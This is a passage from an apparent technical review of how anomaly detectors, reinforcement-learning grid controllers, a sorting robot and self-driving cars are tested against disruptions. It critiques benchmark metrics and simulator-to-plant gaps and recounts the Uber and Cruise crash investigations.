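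The trouble is that long attacks are easy to hit by accident. Imagine a detector that ignores the sensors and flags 1 percent of samples at random. If an attack lasts for 300 samples, the chance of flagging at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the share of attacked samples were the same as in SWaT and every attack were this long, the random detector would have an F1 of about 0.02 before adjustment and 0.94 after it. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a similar result that Kim and colleagues found in practice in 2022. Random scores beat the leading detectors on most benchmarks after adjustment but did worst without it.

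Point adjustment also ignores delay. A detector that flags an attack only in its last minute gets full credit, although a tank may have overflowed long before. One variant gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set number of steps after the attack starts. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) describes another variant, PA%K, which gives full credit only if the detector flags at least K percent of the attack.

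*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested several replacement scores on six general benchmarks. A single random run did not easily produce a high value on any of them. But when Lyu took the best of several random runs, some scores rose steeply, while PA%K and scores based on precision and recall hardly changed. A researcher who tries many settings and publishes the best result can therefore still inflate some of the newer scores.

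Adjustment doesn't always matter. In *SRLR*'s tests on a grid frequency control system, a weak detector's F1 rose only from 0.34 to 0.35.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Without point adjustment, recent detectors reach an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 on SWaT. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors. The best, an autoencoder that uses sequences of readings, scored 0.88 but missed about a fifth of the attacked sequences. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.83 on SWaT and 0.62 on WADI. It attributes the lower score partly to three WADI attacks that changed the readings by less than their normal noise.

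These results look less impressive beside older ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that learns which sensors normally rise and fall together, had already scored 0.88 on SWaT in work covered by *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), but it scored 0.81 in Ozbek and colleagues' comparison. The two studies prepared the data differently, so a similar gap between two different detectors could also come from data preparation.

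A detector's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored the residuals of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI in the same way, without point adjustment. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked sample scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A neural network called TranAD had the highest AUC of the five on HAI, 0.91, and the lowest on SWaT, 0.43. GeCo ranged from 0.68 on WADI to 0.89 on SWaT. Most published detectors have not been compared in this way. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) analysed 609 publications and found that each used 1.3 datasets on average.

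### From a simulator to a real plant

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real sodium test loop with 143 channels. He altered recordings of normal operation to imitate up to nine kinds of fault or attack. He then compared detection rates with false alarms capped at 0.1 percent of normal samples, which is at most about three a day with a decision every 30 seconds.

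The table shows the share of altered samples that the best detector of each type caught. The four classical detectors use statistical methods such as PCA, and the two neural ones are an autoencoder and a forecasting network. The alterations are at the second of four severity levels.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
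| Drifting sensor with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Control loop becoming unstable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Sensor losing precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Earlier readings in place of live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simulator results alone might have led an engineer to trust a neural network to find a drifting sensor, but in the real plant the network would have missed nine in ten altered samples. The simulator was somewhat better at showing the detectors' relative strength, though about 22 percent of detector pairs ranked in a different order in the real plant.

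The classical results look better than any single classical detector would, because they use the best of four detectors for each disturbance, and the best one varies. For example, the detector that looks for sudden changes had an AUC of about 0.44 on sensors pinned to a fixed value, since a pinned sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's. PCA separated the same samples from normal ones almost perfectly. A plant that installs two detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

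Blakely altered the recordings afterwards, so the plant's controllers could not respond as they would have during a real fault. Because the simulator and the sodium loop run different processes, the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from simulation itself. Nearly all the real recording was of steady operation, with no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects that neural networks could do better than simple statistics in a plant that changes often.

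*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) reports a similar drop with process faults instead of imitation attacks. The study tested 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from two real pilot-scale distillation processes. Average scores were far below those usually published for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and no method was consistently the best.

Earlier work had similar results. *IPAL* (2021) tested several SWaT detectors on WADI and HAI, and all had difficulty with HAI's noisier data. Detectors that monitor network traffic have the same problem. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which F1, averaged over types of traffic, fell by up to 30 percentage points on another industrial dataset. Newer tests are designed to expose such weaknesses before anyone installs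 a detector. In *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations* (2026), Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues add sensor dropouts, drift and noise to existing datasets and score whole events instead of single samples.

### When normal operation changes

A detector can also fail on the plant it was trained on. Shi and colleagues set a threshold for each of the five detectors at the 99th percentile of its scores on normal SWaT training data. Each should then have flagged about 1 percent of later normal samples. GeCo flagged 1.3 percent, but the other four flagged 78 to 80 percent, which makes their alarms almost useless to an operator.

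Three of the four detectors still tended to score attacked samples higher than normal ones, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.85, so part of the problem was an outdated threshold. With a threshold based on recent scores, one of them, NSIBF, caught 71 percent of the attacked samples, and its false alarms fell to 3.3 percent. With the same change, another detector, GDN, still flagged 10 percent of normal samples and caught only 16 percent of attacked ones.

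Engineers can also update the detector's reference for normal residuals, but the new data may include an attack. When Shi and colleagues updated the references every hour from recent data, a ten-hour attack on SWaT could become part of what the software treated as normal. They added a guard that paused updates when alarms were frequent, but GeCo's AUC on SWaT still fell from 0.89 to 0.52. The same method raised the AUC of three detectors on WADI by 0.20 to 0.34.

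A rule that updated only references with persistently high scores did better on average than always or never updating. But the rule needed the complete recording, which an operator wouldn't have during an attack. It also worked poorly on the chemical process recordings collected in *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025), where updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings for which the rule recommended it.

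When a factory starts making a new product, its readings may also change in a way that looks like a failure, as *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after such a change until the model has learned the new conditions. This avoids false alarms but leaves the plant without that detector in the meantime.

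### Contaminated training data and hidden attacks

Ozbek and colleagues tested detectors trained on data that included attacked samples labelled "normal". The number of these samples ranged from 1 to 10 percent of the normal training data. In a separate test, they added random noise to some normal samples. Validation and test data stayed clean. The table gives each detector's F1 with clean training data and its lowest F1 across these tests.

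| Detector | How it judges a sample | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded its surroundings are | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training samples | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| PCA | Departure from the main patterns | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.73 | 0.73 |

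Contaminating 1 percent of the training set with attacked samples cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.85 to about 0.34. This detector measures distance to individual training samples, so an attacked sample looks normal if the training set contains a similar one. PCA was more stable because it summarises the whole set, which a few bad samples change less. The isolation forest was also stable, but it missed 42 percent of attacked samples even when trained on clean data. Random noise had little effect on any detector, although the researchers tested only one strength.

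Contamination of training data by old attacks may do less harm in practice than in this experiment. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided SWaT's samples at random, so the contaminated training data and the test data could contain samples taken moments apart during the same attack. An attack absent from the training data might be easier to detect. The results still give a utility reason to check its archive for attacks before training, and to prefer a slightly less accurate detector that loses little accuracy if the check misses some.

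Attackers can also alter live readings so that an attack looks normal to the detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) studied two water distribution systems and found that such changes reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.14 on one dataset. Erba and Tippenhauer followed up in 2022 by testing generic concealment attacks. Blakely's disturbances did not adapt to the detectors, so his detection rates don't apply to an attacker who has studied the detector and tries to stay below its threshold.

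### Fourteen false alarms a day

Rare attacks lead to the same excess of false alarms as rare machine faults. Suppose a detector checks one-minute windows, catches 99 percent of those that contain an attack and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If one window in 100,000 contains an attack, then

false alarms per day = 1,440 × 0.01 ≈ 14

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

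In a working plant, where attacks are rare, only about one in a thousand alarms from a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be real, and operators may stop investigating them. On SWaT's test data, where 12 percent of samples are under attack, the same detector would have a precision of 93 percent and an F1 of 0.96. For half the alarms in the working plant to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that it still applies.

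One reply is that most attacks last longer than a minute, so software can group alarms. It might, for example, alert the operator only after three flagged windows in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one every two years:

1,440 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0014 a day

The detector would still flag all three windows in 97 percent of three-minute attacks. But in practice, false alarms are not independent. When Shi and colleagues' four detectors flagged nearly 80 percent of normal samples, many of the false alarms must have come one after another, and requiring three flagged windows in a row would not have removed those.

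Blakely's forecasting network gave about one score for every 20 from a detector that judged each sample. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would therefore raise about one false alarm a week instead of three a day. But the better of the two neural detectors caught at most 12 percent of the altered samples in the real plant at the second severity level.

Physical checks are another way to reduce the burden. At a 2017 event where teams attacked SWaT, engineers used a detector based on rules that the process should always obey, such as the link between a tank's level and its flows. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports no false alarms from it in normal operation after the event. However, the detector raised alarms when valves failed by themselves, and could not tell these failures from attacks. A utility would want to know about a broken valve,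 but it might waste time looking for an intruder.

Writing such rules by hand is slow. According to Wolsing and colleagues, experts from Singapore's Public Utilities Board spent months trying to model SWaT and failed. GeCo instead learns its equations from data, which may explain why it flagged only 1.3 percent of normal samples in Shi and colleagues' test. At one decision a minute, that would still be about 19 false alarms a day. Blakely found that simple limits on each sensor raised no false alarms but missed nearly every disturbance except the most severe.

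### From a test plant to a working plant

In a test plant, researchers can stage an attack that a utility couldn't risk on a town's water supply, record exactly when it started, and run many detectors on the same data. This makes test plants good for revealing weaknesses in detectors. If a detector has trained on a week of clean data from a small plant and still can't find a sensor stuck at one reading, there is little reason to trust it in a larger plant.

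Good results on SWaT are harder to generalize. Its 36 attacks were deliberately chosen, so they are not a random sample of future attacks. Even if they were, a detector that caught 34 of them could have a true detection rate from about 81 to 99 percent. The seven days of normal operation are also too short to include a change of season or a year of wear. Because researchers have used the same recordings for years, they can tune a new detector to attacks they already know, even unintentionally.

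A utility can fill part of this gap by running a detector for several months without connecting it to any alarm or valve. It would learn how many false alarms to expect in its own plant, including during maintenance and changes in demand. It could also alter copies of its recordings, as Blakely did, to see which sensor faults the detector misses. Neither test would show how often the detector catches real attacks, or whether the operators could keep the water running after an alarm.

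## Experiments on AI that controls equipment

When a fault detector fails, operators miss a warning, but a failing learned controller may open the wrong circuit breaker before anyone can stop it. Researchers therefore test such controllers mostly in simulators. Much of this work is on power grids, partly because a series of public competitions gave researchers a shared simulator.

### Learning by trial and error

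Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that a program called an agent receives a description of its environment (the state), takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that selects an action for each state, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to earn more reward. For the water tank, the state could be the water level and the town's demand, and the action could be a valve setting. The reward might be one point for every five minutes that the level stays between 3 and 9 metres.

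The agent tries to maximise the total

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards what happened:

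Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, each visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error, so the agent needs 22 visits to bring the error below 10 percent of its initial value.

An agent trained on real operating records would rarely encounter a serious disruption 22 times. Suppose a grid has 59 lines, and each fails for four hours once every ten years. The grid would have about six failures a year, spread over 105,120 five-minute steps. If failures were independent, two lines would be out together about once in 60 years. Neural networks can apply what they learned in one state to similar states, but may do so wrongly when the similarity is superficial.

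A simulator can produce as many failures as its designers want, but an agent trained in it practises only on the kinds of failure they thought of, in the proportions they chose.

### The grid competitions of 2020 and 2021

The competition series Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN, used Grid2Op, a simulator designed by the French transmission operator RTE. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition at NeurIPS, an AI conference. Each test scenario simulated one week in five-minute steps and ended as soon as the agent left any demand unmet.

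If a line carried too much power for too long, it disconnected automatically. Its power then flowed through other lines and could overload them too. The agent could prevent this by changing how much the generators produced, which was expensive. It could also redirect power cheaply by changing the topology, meaning how lines connect to each other inside substations. These two options gave it over 70,000 separate actions and 40 adjustable generation settings. Limits on how often it could use the same equipment kept it from switching constantly.

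*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) used the 2020 competition grids, which have 36 substations, 59 lines and about 1.88 × 10²¹ possible topologies. No agent could try them all, but the paper's agent could simulate the immediate effect of an action before taking it, much as a human operator would.

In the robustness track, a program called the opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the share of renewable energy differed from that in the training data. An agent that did nothing scored 0, an immediate blackout scored −100, and completing the week earned 80. Nobody earned any of the last 20 points, which were for reducing operating costs.

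| Robustness entry | Average score | How it chose actions |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first | 59.3 | A neural network refined by an evolutionary method |
| Huawei, second | 46.9 | A network that imitated an expert system, then improved by reinforcement learning |
| tlEEmCES, fifth | 41.4 | An expert system that simulated a limited list of actions |
| Organisers' baseline | About 25 | An expert system |
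| Doing nothing | 0 | None |

Baidu's team first narrowed the possible actions to 1,000. It then used an evolutionary method that repeatedly varied the neural network's parameters and kept variants that performed well, with the reward being how long the grid kept running. This method added about 10 points late in the competition.

The margin over conventional methods was smaller in the adaptability track, where Baidu scored 51.1 and an expert system that simulated 200 selected actions came second with 49.3. The learned agents' scores also depended on conventional methods. All of these agents simulated their best candidate actions before choosing one, and the teams added hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while no line was near its limit.

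The agents left nine of the 24 robustness scenarios unfinished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the adaptability track, the seven unfinished scenarios had 27 or 32 percent renewable energy. The training data covered 10 to 30 percent, so the failures at 27 percent were within the training range.

Training against the opponent may have helped agents even when no opponent was present. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) ran four leading agents in both the NeurIPS competition and an earlier one without an opponent. The NeurIPS agents beat the earlier competition's entrant in both. But the agents came from different teams and used different methods, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference. Training the same agent with and without the opponent would be a cleaner experiment.

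According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the organisers of the 2021 competition again limited the opponent to disconnecting one line at a time, because a more aggressive opponent could have made the contest unrealistic and discouraged entrants. A storm can bring down several neighbouring lines within minutes, so success against single outages is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a storm.

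Later projects changed the task. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a competition built around grids with no carbon emissions, which are harder to control. *RL2Grid* (2025) adds standard tasks to Grid2Op and treats safety limits as explicit constraints, so an agent can no longer offset an overloaded line by earning more reward elsewhere.

### Larger grids and new outages

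Grid2Op's test grids range from 5 to 118 substations, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Good actions are harder to find on larger grids, and recent studies still rely on engineering knowledge to narrow the search.

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted the approach of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Their agent explores a tree of possible actions, simulates where each branch leads and spends more time on promising branches. They conclude that pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient. Their reliable version needed some rules from grid engineering, a simple yes-or-no reward, and observations limited to the load on each line. Using fewer measurements also means that fewer sensor faults can affect the agent's decisions, but each remaining measurement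 matters more.

*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a second neural network to predict the risk of overload after each possible action, so that the agent considers only a short list of actions. This saves computing time, but methods specialised in topology still performed better on the 118-substation grid. If the second network predicts the risk wrongly during an unfamiliar outage, the short list may also leave out the action that would have prevented a blackout.

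Until recently, researchers paid more attention to unfamiliar patterns of supply and demand than to unfamiliar grid layouts. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes itself as the first study to test graph neural networks, which are designed for data about connected points, on layouts absent from training. A line outage changes the layout, so such a test is closer to what happens in a disruption.

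In local distribution networks, an agent can restore service by opening and closing switches to route power around the damage. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) compared two such agents on a simulated network with 123 connection points. The agent with extra information about the network's loops and separate parts supplied more energy in all three test sets of 100 new scenarios, averaging 0.68 to 0.73 against 0.64 to 0.69 for the other agent. However, the standard deviations were about 0.3, several times the difference between the agents. A utility would also want to see the worst scenarios, since the average could look good even if a few neighbourhoods had no power for days.

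### A safety shield that could not stop an overload

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added a safety filter, called a shield, to a learned controller. The shield simulates one step ahead. If a proposed action would load any line above 98 percent of its limit, the shield blocks it and the controller does nothing instead.

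Malik disconnected a line in a small simulated grid with 14 connection points and ran each controller for up to 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| With the shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| With the shield and a higher-level policy | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

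The shield tripled survival. Malik presents it as always enforcing the line limits, but lines still reached 114 percent of their limit, probably because the outage itself overloaded a line. Every available action, including doing nothing, could then fail the shield's check, and blocking them all would leave the overload in place. Unlike the verified backup in a Simplex design, doing nothing is not guaranteed to keep the grid within its limits.

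Malik then moved controllers trained on the small grid to a much larger one without retraining. Every version, including the plain controller, survived all 200 steps. Malik still concludes that plain reinforcement learning is insufficient and says it failed on both grids, which contradicts his own results. At Grid2Op's usual five minutes a step, the test covered less than 17 hours. It may have been too short or too easy to show differences between the designs.

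The paper needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. Its main text includes reconnecting lines and changing generation among the possible actions, but its appendix lists only doing nothing or disconnecting one line. The paper also contains a leftover drafting instruction to replace two figures, so it probably wasn't checked much before publication.

### Wrong measurements

A controller can also fail because it receives false measurements from a healthy grid. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) took an agent already trained on the 14-point grid and altered only the measurements it received, leaving the grid's physics unchanged. They averaged results over 35 episodes, each lasting up to four simulated weeks.

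Three programs altered the measurements. The first imitated ordinary faults by setting a random measurement to zero or multiplying it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The second changed measurements by up to 10 percent at every step to make the agent's preferred action look worse. The third used reinforcement learning to learn when and how to attack. It could steer the agent towards a particular action with changes of up to 10 percent, or replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number.

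| Source of false measurements | Total reward and survival, compared with normal | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Steps to restore the grid's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance of a new one each step | Survival about 95% | 6.1 | 331 |
| Random faults, a new one every step | At least one below 90% | 33.7 | 304 |
| Small changes at every step | Both above 90% | 1.7 | 452 |
| Trained attacker | Both below 30% | 53.4 | 1,057 |

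The trained attacker changed only about one action in 20, yet the grid survived less than a third as long as normal. Random faults, even at their most frequent, changed about one in 30 and did far less harm. The small difference in frequency can't easily explain the large difference in survival, so the attacker probably changed actions when a wrong one would do the most damage. A test with random faults alone would have made the agent look fairly safe.

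Simple checks might stop part of the attack. For example, a control room would normally reject an impossibly large number, and an operator could refuse a strange recommendation. Tjhay and colleagues envision such an operator in real use, but their results don't separate crude attacks from subtle ones or show how many bad actions a person would have caught.

The study is unusual in measuring recovery as well as survival. In one run, the grid returned to its undisturbed state about 20 steps (100 minutes) after a large deviation, but took about 200 steps after a smaller one. Restoration time, measured from the worst point to the best point afterwards, averaged 1,057 steps (more than three and a half days) under the trained attacker. This is not an outage time, because the grid might have returned to acceptable service much earlier.

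Another of its measures, the area between the reward curves with and without false measurements, gives puzzling results. When the chance of a random fault was 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, the area per 1,000 steps was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78, respectively. The trained attacker scored 109, less than random faults at 40 percent, although it did much more damage. The averages may be too noisy to rank the disturbances. An area per 1,000 steps also leaves out the time after a collapse, when customers have no power.

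An inaccurate model of the grid can do more harm than noisy measurements. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) tested a controller for local networks that uses a classifier to predict whether the grid will violate its limits, then decides how much power to curtail. The classifier missed 0.3 percent of violations without noise and 1.2 percent at the highest noise level, where the complete controller still removed 98.8 percent of violations. With an inaccurate grid model, the classifier missed 9.2 percent, or 119 violations.

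Noise pushes some measurements up and others down, so its effects partly cancel out. The inaccurate model consistently made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller curtailed too little. A utility whose maps show a cable as thicker than it is could have the same problem, and better sensors alone would not correct the map.

Engineers can improve poor measurements before they reach the controller. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, used a statistical filter to correct noisy information about electricity demand. They trained agents, stopped them from learning further, and ran them on matching scenarios with uncorrected, corrected and true demand. The correction improved control in a simplified transmission network. It also helped a controller that used hand-written rules,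 which kept the network running longer and with fewer overloads, so a utility could benefit from the filter without installing a learned controller.

### A sorting robot in the dark

For his dissertation *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Rimawi disrupted a real robot, CORAL, which sorts objects from a conveyor belt into red, green and blue boxes. A camera records each object's colours, and a classifier estimates the probability that it belongs in each box. If the highest probability is at least 0.38, the robot sorts the object itself. Otherwise a person does, and the classifier learns from that example.

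After the robot had learned the task, Rimawi switched off the light above the belt. The colours faded, and the robot began asking for help. He measured its performance as the share of the last five objects it had sorted by itself. He considered the robot recovered once this share stayed above a threshold for 30 objects.

Rimawi compared the robot's own rule with three policies for deciding when to ask a person for help. The one-agent policy adds weighted scores for speed and low emissions. The two-agent policy treats the choice as a game between two players. One prioritizes saving time and usually favors letting the robot act, while the other prioritizes saving energy and favors asking the person. Their payoffs double if they agree. The third policy uses Q-learning, with a reward based on the classifier's confidence.

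He ran each policy once on the real robot and 100 times in a simulation with darkened images. The last column gives the simulation's average number of objects from the start of the disruption to recovery.

| Policy | Real robot in the dark | After the light came back | Simulated darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own rule | Recovered | Recovered | 138 |
| One-agent | Did not recover | Did not recover | 122 |
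| Two-agent | Recovered | Recovered | 118 |
| Q-learning | Recovered | Did not recover | 115 |

In simulation, Q-learning needed 23 fewer objects than the robot's own rule. That would save about ten minutes at the pace of a separate test, in which CORAL handled 266 objects in two hours. When Rimawi imitated an attack that altered the images' colour distribution, the results were much closer, with Q-learning averaging 62 objects and the robot's own rule 65.

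In the real runs, the robot's own rule recovered both times, while the one-agent policy never recovered, although it had been faster than that rule in simulation. With only one real run each, chance could explain this difference, but a factory could not choose a policy from the simulation alone.

A more basic problem is that Rimawi's measures of recovery don't include whether objects ended up in the right box. A robot that confidently put red objects in the blue box would score as fully recovered. The threshold of 0.38 is also barely above the 0.33 that a classifier would give each of three boxes if it had no information about the object. With Q-learning, the robot sorted 91 percent of objects by itself in the dark, compared with 53 percent with its own rule. The person therefore did less work, but a factory would also need to know how many objects somebody had to sort again.

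Faster recovery used more energy. During the disruption, average carbon emissions from computing were about twice as high with Q-learning as with the two-agent policy. The comparison with the robot's own rule is less certain because the dissertation lists that rule's emissions as ten times those of the other runs even before the disruption, when conditions were meant to be the same. This is probably a misplaced decimal, since Rimawi's simulations rank the rule lowest.

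Rimawi saved more energy by moving the software from three computers to one, using containers, which package each program with everything it needs. Consumption over two hours fell from 0.6 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours, although the meter showed only one decimal place. He argues that the change also improves resilience, since containers are easy to duplicate and restart. He did not test this by making a component fail, and a broken power supply in the one remaining computer would stop every copy.

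Switching the light back on caused a second disruption because the classifier, having learned what objects looked like in the dark, had partly forgotten how they looked in the light, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rimawi then alternated between normal and disrupted images. By the third change, the robot's own rule produced 1.6 performance readings below the threshold for every reading above it, compared with 0.17 for Q-learning.

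For future work, Rimawi suggests keeping separate models for different conditions and using another model to recognise which conditions apply. The robot could then return to its daylight model when the light came back. The benefit would depend on recognising the conditions correctly, since the daylight model would do badly in the dark.

### Comparing the experiments

The studies address different questions about resilience. The table compares five of the studies on points that affect how far their results apply to a working plant.

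| Study | Was the disruption absent from training? | Was there a conventional controller to compare with? | Did it measure recovery? | Did it use real hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marot and colleagues, robustness track | No, agents could practise against the opponent | Yes, expert systems | No, mainly survival | No |
| *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* | New scenarios on the training network | No, two learned agents | Partly, as energy supplied | No |
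| Malik | Apparently | No | No, survival and line loading | No |
| Tjhay and colleagues | Yes | No, the same agent with correct measurements | Yes | No |
| Rimawi | Yes, but the robot kept learning | Partly, the robot's own rule | Yes, but without accuracy | Yes |

A conventional baseline matters because a disruption may be easy or impossible for any controller. If a learned agent and a simple rule both survive an outage, the result is little evidence that learning helped, and if both fail, the grid may have had too few lines left. Marot and colleagues used expert systems as baselines, so their results are easier to interpret than those of Malik's newer study.

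Controllers with the same survival score can also differ in how close they run the grid to overload. On Malik's large grid, a controller with the higher-level policy but no shield survived all 200 steps with the busiest line at 98 percent of its limit. Plain reinforcement learning also survived all 200 steps, but with the busiest line at 88 percent. A small rise in demand could overload the line in the first case but not in the second.

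In the 2020 competition, agents received the complete state of the grid at every step. On a real grid, measurements can arrive late or not at all, and a circuit breaker may stay closed after a command to open. An agent that has never encountered a stuck breaker might repeat the command or base its next action on the wrong topology. Engineers could test how agents handle such failures in Grid2Op, without risking equipment, by making some commands fail silently and comparing the agent with an expert system in the same scenarios.

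## Records of deployed systems and accidents

Researchers can't choose or repeat an accident as they can a simulated disruption, but its record may include things that simulators usually leave out, such as a distracted operator, a busy phone line or an ambulance trying to get past. The fullest public records concern self-driving cars, because they fail in the street, where bystanders film them and city agencies log the calls. A chemical company may never have to disclose that a plant controller malfunctioned for an hour.

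### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

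The disruption was an everyday one, a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 110 metres away. The car was travelling at roughly 44 miles an hour, a speed from which a car can stop in about 30 metres once the brakes are fully on. But the software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. Fortune (2019) cites the investigators' finding that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software also dropped her earlier positions from its prediction each time it reclassified her, so it did not determine in time that she was moving into the car's path.

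About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software registered an imminent collision, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking, and the operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies. Interior video showed her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, Bus & Motorcoach News reports. The delay made sense only if she was watching the road, but nothing in the car intervened when she wasn't. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

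Uber later told the investigators that its new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, leaving more than enough distance to stop. A company's replay of a crash it has already studied shows that its engineers fixed that case, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### The Cruise collision and a fallback that did harm

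On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, also hit her. Cruise described this second impact as unavoidable. The taxi's worst action was to drive forward afterwards with her underneath.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes a second-by-second reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the woman fell out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the software then mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. The car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact, but to pull over after a side collision, so it moved about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her with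 it. It had also misjudged its own position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman was injured but survived.

Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it is safe only if the car's surroundings are clear, and here the software chose to pull over using the same faulty perception that had lost track of the pedestrian. A Simplex design could fail in the same way if its decision module and backup controller relied on one bad sensor. A human also had little chance of intervening. At 7.7 miles an hour, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, and even with the start and stop included, a remote assistant would hardly have had time to look at the video.

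A simpler rule would keep the car still after any contact with a person until a human has checked. A Waymo robotaxi that hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026 behaved roughly this way. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that a remote assistant called 911 and later directed it to the kerb. The student had already walked to the kerb with minor injuries, so this case was much easier than the one in 2023.

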